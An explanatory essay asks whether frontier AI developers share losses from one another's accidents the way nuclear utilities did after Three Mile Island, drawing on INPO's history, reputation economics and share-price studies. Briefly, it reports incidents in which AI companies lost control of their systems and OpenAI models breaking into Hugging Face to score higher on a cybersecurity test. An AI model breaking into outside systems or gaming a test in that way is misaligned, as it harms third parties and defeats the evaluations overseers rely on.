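# Whether frontier AI developers are mutual hostages like nuclear operators

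## Three Mile Island and the phrase "hostages of each other"

Companies are mutual hostages when a serious accident at any one of them would cause a large net loss to each of the others. The idea comes from the American nuclear power industry, whose plant owners began to see themselves this way after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. They founded a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect one another's plants. In the autumn of 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI companies lost control of their systems, two academics proposed this arrangement as a model for the companies that build the most capable AI. Their argument holds only if an accident at one AI developer would hurt its rivals badly enough to give them a reason to police it.

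### The accident

The second reactor at Three Mile Island had been running for about three months when, at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water drain away. A lamp in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only whether the valve's control had power. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators turned off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically. Roughly half the core melted, though investigators learned this only years later. The containment building held most of the radiation, but more than 140,000 people left the area. As J. Samuel Walker recounts in *Three Mile Island* (2004), a team of federal experts projected about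 one additional cancer death among everyone living within fifty miles.

A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the equipment was good enough that the event would have stayed minor if people had not failed. It found operator training shallow and managers slow to act on safety information. Much the same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where an operator closed a backup valve in time. Neither the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave other owners an effective warning. Weaknesses of this kind could exist at any plant, so utilities that had no part in the accident had reason to fear both a repeat elsewhere and a loss of public trust in all of them. Walker writes that they concluded a badly run plant threatened the reputation and finances of every other, including those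 with strong records. Other utilities were already affected, because the NRC suspended new permits and licences for the whole industry while it worked out what had gone wrong.

### What the utilities built

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee to coordinate their response, and in December 1979 the industry founded INPO. The institute began work the following month with plans for a staff of two hundred and an annual budget of $11 million, all of it from the utilities. It writes standards for running a plant, and its teams visit each site and rate it against those standards from 1 (the best) to 4 (significant operational problems). INPO does not publish the ratings. It influences utility executives mainly through peer pressure, a method that one scholar quoted by Walker called "management by embarrassment".

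Industry leaders feared another accident, but they also wanted to leave the NRC less to do by improving management themselves, because the agency had started to look at how utilities managed their plants as well as at the machinery. From the start, INPO's members also faced a regulator that could impose penalties more serious than embarrassment.

The Peach Bottom case shows how hard it is to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's. In 1987 it came out that operators and shift supervisors at this Pennsylvania plant routinely slept on duty. INPO pressed the owner's board of directors to replace its chief executive and operating officials, and it did. But the NRC had also shut the plant, and kept it shut for two years. The lost output gave the board its own reasons to listen, so nobody can say what INPO would have achieved without the closure.

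The industry's general record raises the same difficulty. Plants produced power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s and 70 percent a decade later, and from the mid-1980s automatic shutdowns, safety-system failures and workers' radiation exposure all fell. In those years INPO was inspecting plants and accrediting training programmes, while the NRC was adding resident inspectors and tightening the licensing of senior operators.

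Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of this change, and writers now apply its title phrase to AI. Each utility was a hostage because its future depended on conduct it did not control. Even if it trained its operators well and maintained its valves, it could lose the public's tolerance because of a mistake at another company's plant. Every owner therefore had a stake in how the worst performer behaved. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation", in which companies are policed by the community they belong to, and he treats "industrial morality" and "communal pressure" as its two elements. He holds, against the conventional view, that an industry's regulation of itself can work remarkably well.

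### The lawsuit over the reactor

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep things quiet, and the litigation that followed the accident shows why. In March 1980 General Public Utilities (GPU), the parent of the company that operated Three Mile Island, sued Babcock & Wilcox and blamed it for the accident. The trial opened on 1 November 1982 and damaged GPU's image. *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reprints a passage from *The American Lawyer* saying that GPU looked as bad as, or worse than, the fictional utility in *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident released twelve days before the real one. Staff had falsified figures for cooling-system leaks that would otherwise have forced the plant to close for repairs. The operations chief had got someone else to take his licensing examination,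 and his superiors sent the result to the NRC knowing that he had not taken it himself.

The two companies settled on 24 January 1983, less than three months into the trial. Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give GPU up to $37 million in rebates on equipment and services over ten years. That was a small fraction of the claim. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) put the claim at $4 billion, but Three Mile Island Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island* states that GPU first sought $500 million.

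Other plant owners stood to gain from an early end to the trial, whichever side was right, because each day the public heard more testimony about how badly another owner had run a reactor. This gave them a motive to press GPU to settle, but it isn't evidence that any of them did. The watchdog group's chronology gives no reason for the settlement, and GPU may have accepted modest rebates because its own conduct had weakened its case.

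What had already come out remained public after the settlement. NRC staff reviewed the court record and reported their findings in *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox-General Public Utilities Lawsuit* (1983). Later that year federal prosecutors charged the operator, Metropolitan Edison, over the false leak figures, and it pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others. Still, companies that share a reputation lose from publicity about a failure as well as from the failure itself, so they have an incentive to hide faults as well as to fix them. Keeping INPO's ratings confidential does some of both. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish, but people who live near a site rated 4 have no way to learn its rating.

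### The phrase reaches AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, which takes more computing power than most companies can afford. In late 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has several more, including DeepSeek.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are much older than the current argument, and most readers will know the one with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about arms races, treaties and international inspectors. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the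 risks. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear arrangement would fail for AI.

INPO belongs to the civilian side of that history, as does an earlier version of the argument about shared losses. Trout (2025) wrote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the industry's collective reputation. He classed this as a collective action problem, in which each company acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off. On that view, shared exposure is as much a reason to expect too little care as to expect mutual policing, because a developer that takes precautions pays for them alone but protects the whole industry's reputation.

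David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, is more hopeful. He argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that Three Mile Island had shown the utilities that bad performance by any firm would destroy public confidence in all of them, and that AI companies should build their own version of INPO. Later that month, in the KPBS radio interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he used Rees's phrase, saying that the industry was no better than its worst performer and that the utilities were "all hostages of each other". Victor discloses that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute firsthand but is not a neutral judge of how well it has worked.

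Victor's proposal separates two jobs that people call regulation. One is to learn about new risks and spread what is learned about avoiding them, which is what he says INPO does. The other is to impose binding rules and punish those who break them. Victor thinks AI executives who ask for regulation mostly want the first, while some companies and the Trump administration fear the second so much that they resist both. He argues that inspectors for the first job must come from the industry, because a review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. He sees the beginnings of such a system in two proposals from AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for "embedded evaluators" who work inside a developer and check that it understands its risks. Victor likes what the evaluators would do but thinks the scheme is not independent enough. Demis Hassabis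 of Google DeepMind had sketched a body similar to the self-regulatory ones in finance.

Victor concedes that few AI companies will lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets, so he would hire concerned engineers and pay them well enough to stay. He also concedes that competition is fierce and that any scheme is vulnerable to a company that refuses to join or stalls. He doubts that any incident so far has been bad enough to prompt a serious system. Self-regulating industries, he says, usually act because they expect the government to step in if they do not, and he suspects that Washington can no longer make that threat believable. This is his most damaging concession, given how much INPO owed to the NRC. In the interview he added that nuclear experience is mainly about operating a known technology safely, while part of the danger in AI lies in inventing it. For that he would look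 to other precedents, such as the early years of genetic engineering.

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, made a similar case in October 2026 in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He wants developers to evaluate each other's frontier models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that none of them will build, and give independent auditors the power to check. The state would enforce all this. To show what one failure can do, he cites the fall in US public support for nuclear energy from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. The industry had other troubles in those years, so the accident may not explain the whole drop.

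Bhardwaj acknowledges that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights. He says private coordination can turn into a cartel or public-relations theatre, and that it works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. He considers a catastrophic AI blunder less existential than a nuclear one, whereas Victor thinks some AI risks are much bigger. Bhardwaj also infers too much from the executives' recent statements. He takes rivals' calls for mutual scrutiny as an admission that the risk has become collective. The executives may believe that, but a company that is ahead, or whose competitor has just had an embarrassing incident, could make the same call for less cooperative reasons.

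Victor and Bhardwaj also mean slightly different things by "hostages". Victor means that one company's accident would lose the others the public's confidence. Bhardwaj says this too, but he first argues that if one developer pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow, and that if one releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the others may take it as permission. A company in that position is hostage to its rival's speed even if no accident happens. Its quickest way to protect itself is to hurry, which is close to the opposite of what the utilities did after 1979.

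## What it means for companies to be mutual hostages

Mutual hostages have good reason to fear each other's failures, as the owners of nuclear plants did after 1979. An AI developer that speeds up because its rival has sped up is instead afraid that the rival will succeed.

An accident at one company affects its rivals in two opposite ways, so whether the companies are mutual hostages depends on each rival's net loss. The contagion effect is the harm rivals suffer through new regulation, lost trust or more expensive capital. The competitive effect is what they gain when customers, staff or investors leave the company at fault for them. A rival's net spillover is its contagion loss minus its competitive gain, and for mutual hostages this figure is large and positive. If it is negative, the rivals profit from the accident and have no financial reason to prevent the next one.

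Trouble for some companies can either help or hurt others in their industry, and it did both to American breweries when states began to prohibit alcohol. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite research showing that after one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in the states next door. But where too many neighbouring states had bans, brewing began to lose legitimacy, and the number of local breweries fell.

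Companies in a race may also be mutual hostages, but the race is a separate problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to strengthen its defenses. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. Neither man was discussing how one company's accident harms another.

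The remedies also differ. Racing companies need a pacing agreement to slow or limit the development of more capable models, while mutual hostages need peer evaluation, in which experts from a company's competitors, or from a body the companies jointly run, inspect its practices. Two companies could agree to slow down even if neither would lose money from the other's accidents, and a group of companies could inspect each other's safeguards while still building as fast as they could.

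### Why outsiders judge companies together

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), the economist Jean Tirole explains why one member's conduct can damage a whole group. He reasons that outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they fill the gaps in what they know about one member with what they know about the rest. The group's reputation would be irrelevant if outsiders saw every record perfectly, because they would judge each member separately, and no member would have a reason to protect it if outsiders saw nothing of those records.

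In Tirole's model, an employer meets a worker and offers one of two tasks. The more valuable task goes badly wrong if the worker cheats, while the other suffers less. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the quick gain against their future prospects. The employer doesn't always find out that a worker has cheated before, so it also has to consider how workers generally behave. When most workers are honest, a worker with a clean record gets the valuable task, so those who weigh the gain stay honest. If employers are suspicious of workers in general, a clean record helps little and those same workers cheat. A single bad period can then do permanent damage, because new workers are suspected for what earlier workers did and gain little by being honest.

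If companies behave like these workers, a shared bad reputation costs them money and weakens each one's motive to be careful, since the public will distrust even a careful company. Tirole's groups were made up of people inside a firm or a society. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett extended the idea to whole industries. They called the result a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture or fishery that many people use and any of them can ruin. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) explain that companies share such a commons whenever one company's actions change how observers judge another.

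Companies can also share a loss without sharing a reputation, because a regulator may find it easier to impose one rule on everybody. When the US government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup. After Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended new licences for owners with good and bad records alike. Activists can also create a shared risk by choosing a target almost arbitrarily. Barnett and King mention protests against Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, though conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better.

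Contagion is likely to be strongest when people don't understand the technology. Barnett and King cite the observation that a train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, while a small mishap at a nuclear waste store can cause disproportionate alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. They also propose that a major crisis makes later accidents more contagious, because observers start to see the whole industry differently. After September 2001, lapses in airline security that had once passed unnoticed drew national attention. If this is right, companies may become mutual hostages only after the first disaster, so being mutual hostages would not help them prevent it.

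AI developers probably share only part of their reputations. Trout notes that outsiders can compare the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, since benchmarks measure how often each one invents facts and reviewers document faulty code. Business customers find it much harder to foresee what a widely deployed system will do. By Tirole's reasoning, developers should have largely separate reputations for everyday errors and a shared one for catastrophes, because few outsiders can judge how well a company guards against them.

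A company could try to separate its reputation from its peers' by showing that it is safer. If it succeeded, an accident at another company would harm it less and might even bring it customers. Yue and Ingram doubt that one company can usually do this alone, and note that activists often prefer to target the more responsible companies, which are more likely to give in. They also point out that the companies most alike are the most likely to share a reputation and are also each other's closest competitors. Similarity therefore increases both contagion and the customers to be won, so we can infer little from it about the net spillover.

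### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are five equal developers, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in any year. A developer can cut its own chance to 1 percent by spending $0.5 billion a year on precautions. An accident costs the developer responsible $20 billion and each of the other four a net $15 billion.

A developer deciding alone would spend $0.5 billion on the precaution and save only $0.2 billion a year on its own accidents (1 percent of $20 billion), so it declines. But its precaution would also save each of the other four developers $0.15 billion (1 percent of $15 billion), or $0.6 billion in total, so the group would save $0.8 billion for $0.5 billion. If all five took the precaution, each would spend $0.5 billion and save $0.8 billion, with $0.2 billion coming from its own accidents and $0.6 billion from its rivals'.

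The table gives one developer's average yearly cost, counting both accident losses and spending on precautions.

| | The other four take the precaution | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| This developer takes it | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |
| This developer does not | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

Whatever the others do, this developer is $0.3 billion better off without the precaution. It does best by free riding, which means skipping its own precautions while benefiting from those of others. But when all five reason this way, each pays $1.6 billion a year instead of $1.3 billion. This situation is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race, which may be why people so easily confuse the two.

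Being a hostage gives a company a reason to police others, but no reason to be more careful itself. If the loss that an accident causes each bystander rose from $15 billion to $50 billion, the developer's decision about its own precautions would not change, because they do nothing to prevent accidents at other companies and would still save it only $0.2 billion. But the value it places on the other four being careful would rise from $0.6 billion a year to $2 billion.

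With the original figures, a joint body could deter a member from carelessness by threatening a penalty of more than $0.3 billion a year. If its inspectors caught only one careless member in three, the penalty would have to exceed $0.9 billion. Each developer should be willing to accept such a threat because it gains $0.3 billion a year when all five are bound, provided its share of the body's running costs is less than that gain.

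Companies sometimes cooperate even when there is no penalty for refusing. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows the chemical industry over ten years, reports evidence that companies took part in a joint programme to keep it going, rather than for benefits reserved for members. This can happen in the example if each developer believes the scheme would collapse without it. Its choice is then between a cost of $1.3 billion with everyone careful and $1.6 billion with nobody careful, so it stays. That belief is plausible with five members, but less so with fifty, because each could expect the rest to carry on without it.

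Competition reduces what rivals lose from an accident. Suppose that contagion costs each rival $15 billion, but that each also gains $10 billion of business from the developer at fault, leaving a net loss of $5 billion. One developer's precaution then saves it $0.2 billion a year and saves the other four $0.2 billion in total, which is less than the $0.5 billion the precaution costs. All four would regret the accident, but insisting on the precaution wouldn't be worth it to them. For a cut of one percentage point in the annual risk to be worth $0.5 billion, an accident must cost the group $50 billion. The developer responsible bears $20 billion of that, so the precaution pays for the group only if each rival's net loss is at least $7.5 billion.

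The same reasoning works for any figures. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the chance of an accident by *r*, and an accident costs the developer responsible *L* and each of its *n* − 1 rivals a net *N*. The developer takes the precaution unprompted if *rL* is greater than *c*. The group gains from it if *r*(*L* + (*n* − 1)*N*) is greater than *c*. Policing is useful when the group would gain but the developer would not act unprompted. It would be unnecessary if, say, so many customers left a careless developer that an accident cost it more than $50 billion.

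Real developers also differ in size and in what they have to lose. If one of the five would lose only $2 billion from an accident at another developer, the other four's precautions would be worth just $0.08 billion a year to it, and its own would be worth $0.2 billion. It would therefore refuse a joint scheme that required it to spend $0.5 billion. Its rivals would still lose $15 billion each if it had an accident. Because they are much more hostage to it than it is to them, they would have to pay it or force it to join.

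### Public harm, pledges and honest mistakes

These sums leave out the harm an accident does to the public. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) starts from the traditional assumption that industrial pollution is a pure externality, a harm that falls on other people and costs the polluter nothing. Companies have a selfish reason to prevent such harm only to the extent that it also hurts them, for example by damaging their reputation. Suppose that an accident also did $200 billion of harm to the public that no developer paid for, and that the precaution cost $1 billion a year. Each developer that took it would benefit the public by $2 billion a year but the five developers by only $0.8 billion in total, so they would not take it. Even if the companies policed each other perfectly, they would enforce only the level of safety that suits them.

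Companies may be able to protect themselves from one another's accidents without becoming safer. Barnett and King observe that a joint body can reduce the damage accidents do to its members by lobbying regulators together, or by telling people about the dangers in advance so that an accident reveals nothing new. Frank warnings help the people who receive them, but neither method makes an accident less likely, so such a body could satisfy its members and leave the public as exposed as before.

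The economists Thomas Schelling and Oliver Williamson used an older meaning of "hostage" to explain how promises become credible. A ruler who wanted the other side to trust his promise to keep a treaty might hand over his son, who would be returned if he kept it. These hostages are given deliberately, and the side holding them decides whether to harm or release them. Nobody pledged the nuclear utilities to each other, and no utility could release another from the consequences of an accident at its own plants. But pledges could be useful to companies that are already exposed to each other. If each AI developer deposited $1 billion with a joint body and lost it if found careless, that loss would be the penalty that the worked example calls for.

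Shared losses can also be confused with the unilateralist's curse, a problem among well-meaning people that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named. When several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each judges independently whether it is safe, the person who most underestimates the danger is the one who acts. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is about 23 percent. With ten developers, it is about 40 percent. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of release would fall to roughly 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are unrelated. Companies that use similar methods and read the same research are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes a second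 opinion less useful.

Trout finds both problems in AI. His example of the curse is an idealistic founder who doesn't care about losing money, is convinced they have made superhuman AI safe, and releases it over the objections of the few outsiders who know about it. He also suspects that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A penalty works on a company that knows it is taking a risk but expects to lose little from it. It does much less to deter someone who sincerely believes there is no risk. That person has to be shown the evidence or outvoted. Peer evaluation could help with both problems, but only if the evaluators can stop a release as well as punish a careless company afterwards.

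### The hostage argument in five premises

The hostage argument holds that shared losses give AI developers both a reason to police each other, as the nuclear operators did, and the ability to do it. It rests on five premises:

1. A serious accident at one developer would cause the others a large net loss.
2. That loss outweighs what each developer gains by cutting corners, or a sanction can make it do so.
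3. One body can bring in every developer able to cause such an accident.
4. Its members can observe and judge each other's practices.
5. The law allows them to do this.

Developers would have no reason to police each other unless they faced a large net loss. In the worked example, the loss must be at least $7.5 billion for each rival, but this threshold depends on what precautions cost and how well they work.

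The argument needs the premise about cutting corners because a company can dread its rivals' accidents and still skimp on its own safeguards. In the example, when all five developers are careful, each avoids $0.8 billion in losses and gives up $0.5 billion in savings. A developer that is careful alone avoids less than it gives up, so a sanction has to make up the difference. Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin, whose writings shaped how economists think about shared goods, expected groups without an outside enforcer to fail at this point. Elinor Ostrom later found fishing communities and forest users that had succeeded. In Barnett and King's summary, they could negotiate common rules, check whether members followed them, and enforce them. Business rivals may not even agree on a rule. Yue and Ingram recount that after a sweatshop scandal in California in 1995, some clothing companies tried to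 form an alliance against such practices, and their competitors dismissed it as another way of competing.

Membership matters because a developer outside the body can cause an accident that members pay for. As worded, though, this premise is stronger than it needs to be. If a sixth developer in the example stayed out and kept its 2 percent risk, it would cost each member $0.3 billion a year, but the members' own precautions would still be worth more than they cost. An outsider does more damage when it wins customers from members slowed down by their precautions, or when it is so reckless that the public will probably lose faith in AI companies whatever the members do. Developers already coordinate some of their work on risk through an association, the Frontier Model Forum. According to a proposal in Lawfare for a government-supervised industry body, every major developer except xAI belongs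 to the Forum, but the Forum cannot compel anyone to join.

Members must also be able to tell good practice from bad, or they will sanction the wrong companies. Tirole's example of a carmaker fits INPO closely. A buyer knows only the maker's name and cannot tell which worker did a poor job, but the maker can, and it protects its reputation by dismissing that worker. If the maker could not tell either, no worker would have a reason to be careful and the maker's reputation would soon be worthless. Nuclear operators could police each other because they could see inside each other's plants, which the public could not. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds that the assessment must be impartial, and that the more successful schemes often bring in third parties to make it.

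Competitors who meet to set standards and punish offenders can look much like a cartel. Barnett and King say that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central body to control and sanction its members. That leaves companies with voluntary programmes, which may be too weak if it takes sanctions to make care worthwhile.

Even if all five premises are true, developers might still fail to act. Yue and Ingram studied the New York Clearing House Association, through which the city's banks limited the spread of panics by policing one another. They credit its success partly to formal powers of inspection, sanction and exclusion, which the premises cover, and partly to the banks' earlier experience of working together and a close-knit community in which defectors faced serious consequences.

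A false premise doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because a government could make some of the premises true. It could require every developer to join, exempt safety work from antitrust law, or impose the penalties itself. It could also increase the losses that rivals share by making all developers pay towards the damage any one of them causes. But the more of this a government has to do, the less developers' fear of each other's accidents explains their caution.

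## Whether one company's accident harms its rivals: nuclear power and other industries

The accident at Three Mile Island cost other nuclear utilities money, though far less than it cost the plant's owner. In the best-known study, the utilities that relied most on nuclear power lost about 7 percent of their share value. Chemical companies also lost value after the Bhopal disaster in India in 1984. But after accidents involving Boeing and the self-driving car company Cruise, their main rivals gained.

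Economists usually measure such effects with an event study. They estimate how much a company's share price normally moves with the stock market, use this to predict its return in the days after the accident, and attribute any difference between the actual and predicted returns to the accident. If a utility's shares usually move half as much as the market, and the market falls 2 percent in the week after an accident, the predicted fall is 1 percent. If the shares fall 4 percent, the other 3 percentage points are an "abnormal" loss.

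A rival's abnormal share-price loss after an accident roughly measures the accident's net effect on that rival, because the price reflects both the contagion and the competitive gains that investors expect. This measure excludes losses to customers or the public, and anything investors had already foreseen.

### Share prices after Three Mile Island

*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) followed 83 electric utilities for five weeks after the accident. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) summarizes the results. The average utility lost 4 percent. Utilities with at least 20 percent of their capacity in nuclear plants lost 6.6 percent, and those with reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the damaged reactor, lost 6.9 percent.

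Since the last two figures are so close, investors may have worried more about the future of nuclear power than about a fault in one make of reactor. The comparison is rough because the two groups overlapped and may have differed in other ways.

A second study from 1983, by Hill and Schneeweis, compared 34 nuclear utilities with 30 that had no nuclear plants. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) reports that the nuclear group lost value in the month of the accident and the month after, while the other group's losses were small enough to be chance. So the accident hurt utilities with nuclear plants but didn't visibly benefit those without them.

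Aktar's own analysis covers 88 utilities over only four trading days, when nobody yet knew how bad the accident was. They lost about 1 percent on average. Other things equal, each extra 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a further loss of about 0.5 points. Having a nuclear plant under construction added about 1.4 points, and already being in trouble with the NRC added about 2.6. By these estimates, a utility with 40 percent nuclear capacity, a plant under construction and existing trouble with the NRC lost about 6 points more than one with none of these.

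Investors were therefore judging nuclear owners partly on their own records. An owner in good standing with the NRC had less to lose from another company's accident than a badly run one. This weakens the case that the best operators were hostages of the worst, since the companies most exposed to a rival's accident were often those most likely to have one. But investors' judgments also gave poor performers a reason to resolve their problems before the next accident, even if it happened at another company.

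Aktar also found that utilities lost about 0.7 points more for each additional 100,000 people living within ten miles of their plants. The evidence is weak, and the population figures date from after 1990, but the result suggests that investors were considering which plants could do the most harm.

Lenders reacted as well. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond rose for all electric utilities after the accident, and by much more for those with nuclear plants. Building a nuclear plant takes years of borrowing, so higher interest was a serious form of contagion. But *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found no significant loss at the insurance companies that jointly covered nuclear plants.

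### The case against a lasting loss

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, doubted that the accident had harmed other utilities at all. They tracked 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities from sixty weeks before the accident to sixty weeks after. In both groups, the running total of abnormal returns fluctuated around zero. The exception was GPU, the owner of Three Mile Island, whose total was −122 percent after a year and −87 percent at the end of the sixty weeks. The total could fall below −100 percent because the method adds up weekly shortfalls.

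They then used a second method, which allows for a change in how strongly a share follows the market and for links between one week's return and the next. Under this method, even GPU's loss was no longer statistically significant. In the later version of their work, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986), they say their results conflict with those of Bowen and his co-authors.

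The second method found no significant loss at GPU, which is a reason to distrust it. Six weeks after the accident, GPU had cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs. Such a test can't rule out a 5 percent loss at other companies.

A small effect is also hard to detect over a period as long as sixty weeks. After the accident, the nuclear group's weekly returns had a standard deviation of 2.1 percent. If each week was independent of the last, ordinary fluctuation would typically have moved the group's total return by about 16 percent over sixty weeks (2.1 multiplied by the square root of 60), which could easily hide a drop of 4 to 7 percent in the first five weeks. The study does make it unlikely that other utilities suffered a lasting loss on anything like the scale of GPU's.

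Chen and colleagues found that weekly swings in share prices roughly doubled in size after the accident at both nuclear and non-nuclear utilities, while those of the market as a whole barely grew. Very little of the increase came from utility shares moving more closely with the market. In standard finance theory, investors who hold shares in many companies can ignore swings unrelated to the market, because they cancel out across a portfolio. If investors behaved that way, the accident did not raise the return that shareholders required. If they did not, it made raising money more expensive even for utilities with no reactors, which fits the rise in bond premiums.

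A thesis using a different model, *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors*, finds that market-related risk did increase after the accident. The increase was largest at companies running nuclear plants, but risk also rose at companies that had only committed money to future ones. The thesis also notes that about two weeks before the accident, the NRC had ordered five working nuclear plants to close while it re-examined their safety. That order had already given investors a reason to rethink nuclear power, so some of the measured increase may be due to it rather than to Three Mile Island.

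### New rules and cancelled plants

The NRC was harder on owners of reactors like the damaged one than on other utilities, and hardest on GPU. In the spring of 1979 the other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down while their owners changed equipment, procedures and operator training. Most were running again within months. GPU had a second, undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI-2* reports that in July 1979 the NRC ordered GPU to keep it shut indefinitely. It did not restart until 1985.

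Utilities with other makes of reactor were also harmed. Besides the licensing pause, Bowen and his co-authors list tighter safety rules, delays in certifying finished plants, and continuing pressure to restrict or ban nuclear power. A finished plant earns nothing until it is certified, but its owner still pays interest on the construction loans. This may be why companies with plants under construction lost so much of their share value.

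Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment. They say it caused a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of NRC safety regulation. State commissions, which set electricity prices, also became more likely to stop utilities from passing their operating costs on to customers, at the same time as the new rules raised those costs.

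The cost of the rules is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues quote speculation among utility executives that the accident would add billions of dollars to the cost of nuclear power. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, cite a much later estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that regulation costs the average American nuclear plant about $60 million a year. But that figure includes NRC fees and liability costs, and some of it would exist even if Three Mile Island had never happened.

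Many of the plant cancellations, which look like the largest loss, had causes other than the 1979 accident. According to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*, American utilities cancelled orders for 117 nuclear plants between 1972 and 1990, so the cancellations began seven years before the accident. New orders had also fallen, from about forty in 1973 to two in 1978. De Bondt and Makhija (1988), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, blame inflation, licensing delays, uncertainty about future rules and obstruction by environmental groups. They say these problems were already chronic by 1979 and that the accident only made them worse.

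This objection is strong against the claim that Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants in America, but weaker against the share-price studies. Investors already knew about rising costs and falling orders before the accident on 28 March 1979, so these could not have caused a sudden drop in share prices in the days that followed. The accident probably took a few percent off the value of an industry already in decline and made a recovery less likely.

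Share prices also don't reflect all of the harm. When a utility abandoned a half-built plant, its state commission's accounting rules determined how the loss was split between shareholders and customers, and taxpayers could end up paying part of it too. Where customers paid, investors had less reason to sell, and the utility had less reason to care about the next accident at another company.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

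Two later accidents show how far contagion can spread. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was of a type that almost no American utility used. It used graphite to keep the nuclear reaction going, while American reactors used water, and many people considered the American design safer. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 followed an earthquake and a tsunami, which were not a danger to many foreign plants. The table gives average abnormal returns over three trading days for Chernobyl, from Aktar, and over five for Fukushima, from Ferstl and colleagues.

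| Accident | Companies | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | All 99 US utilities studied | −2.1% |
| Chernobyl | 6 with more than 40 percent nuclear | −2.6% |
| Chernobyl | 27 building nuclear plants | −4.5% |
| Chernobyl | 17 already in trouble with regulators | −5.6% |
| Chernobyl | 37 with no nuclear plants or plans | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Fukushima | 9 Japanese nuclear utilities | −9.9% |
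| Fukushima | The same, without the plant's owner | −3.0% |
| Fukushima | 1 French nuclear utility | −6.3% (weakly significant) |
| Fukushima | 2 German nuclear utilities | −6.4% (weakly significant) |
| Fukushima | 17 US nuclear utilities | −3.2% (not significant) |

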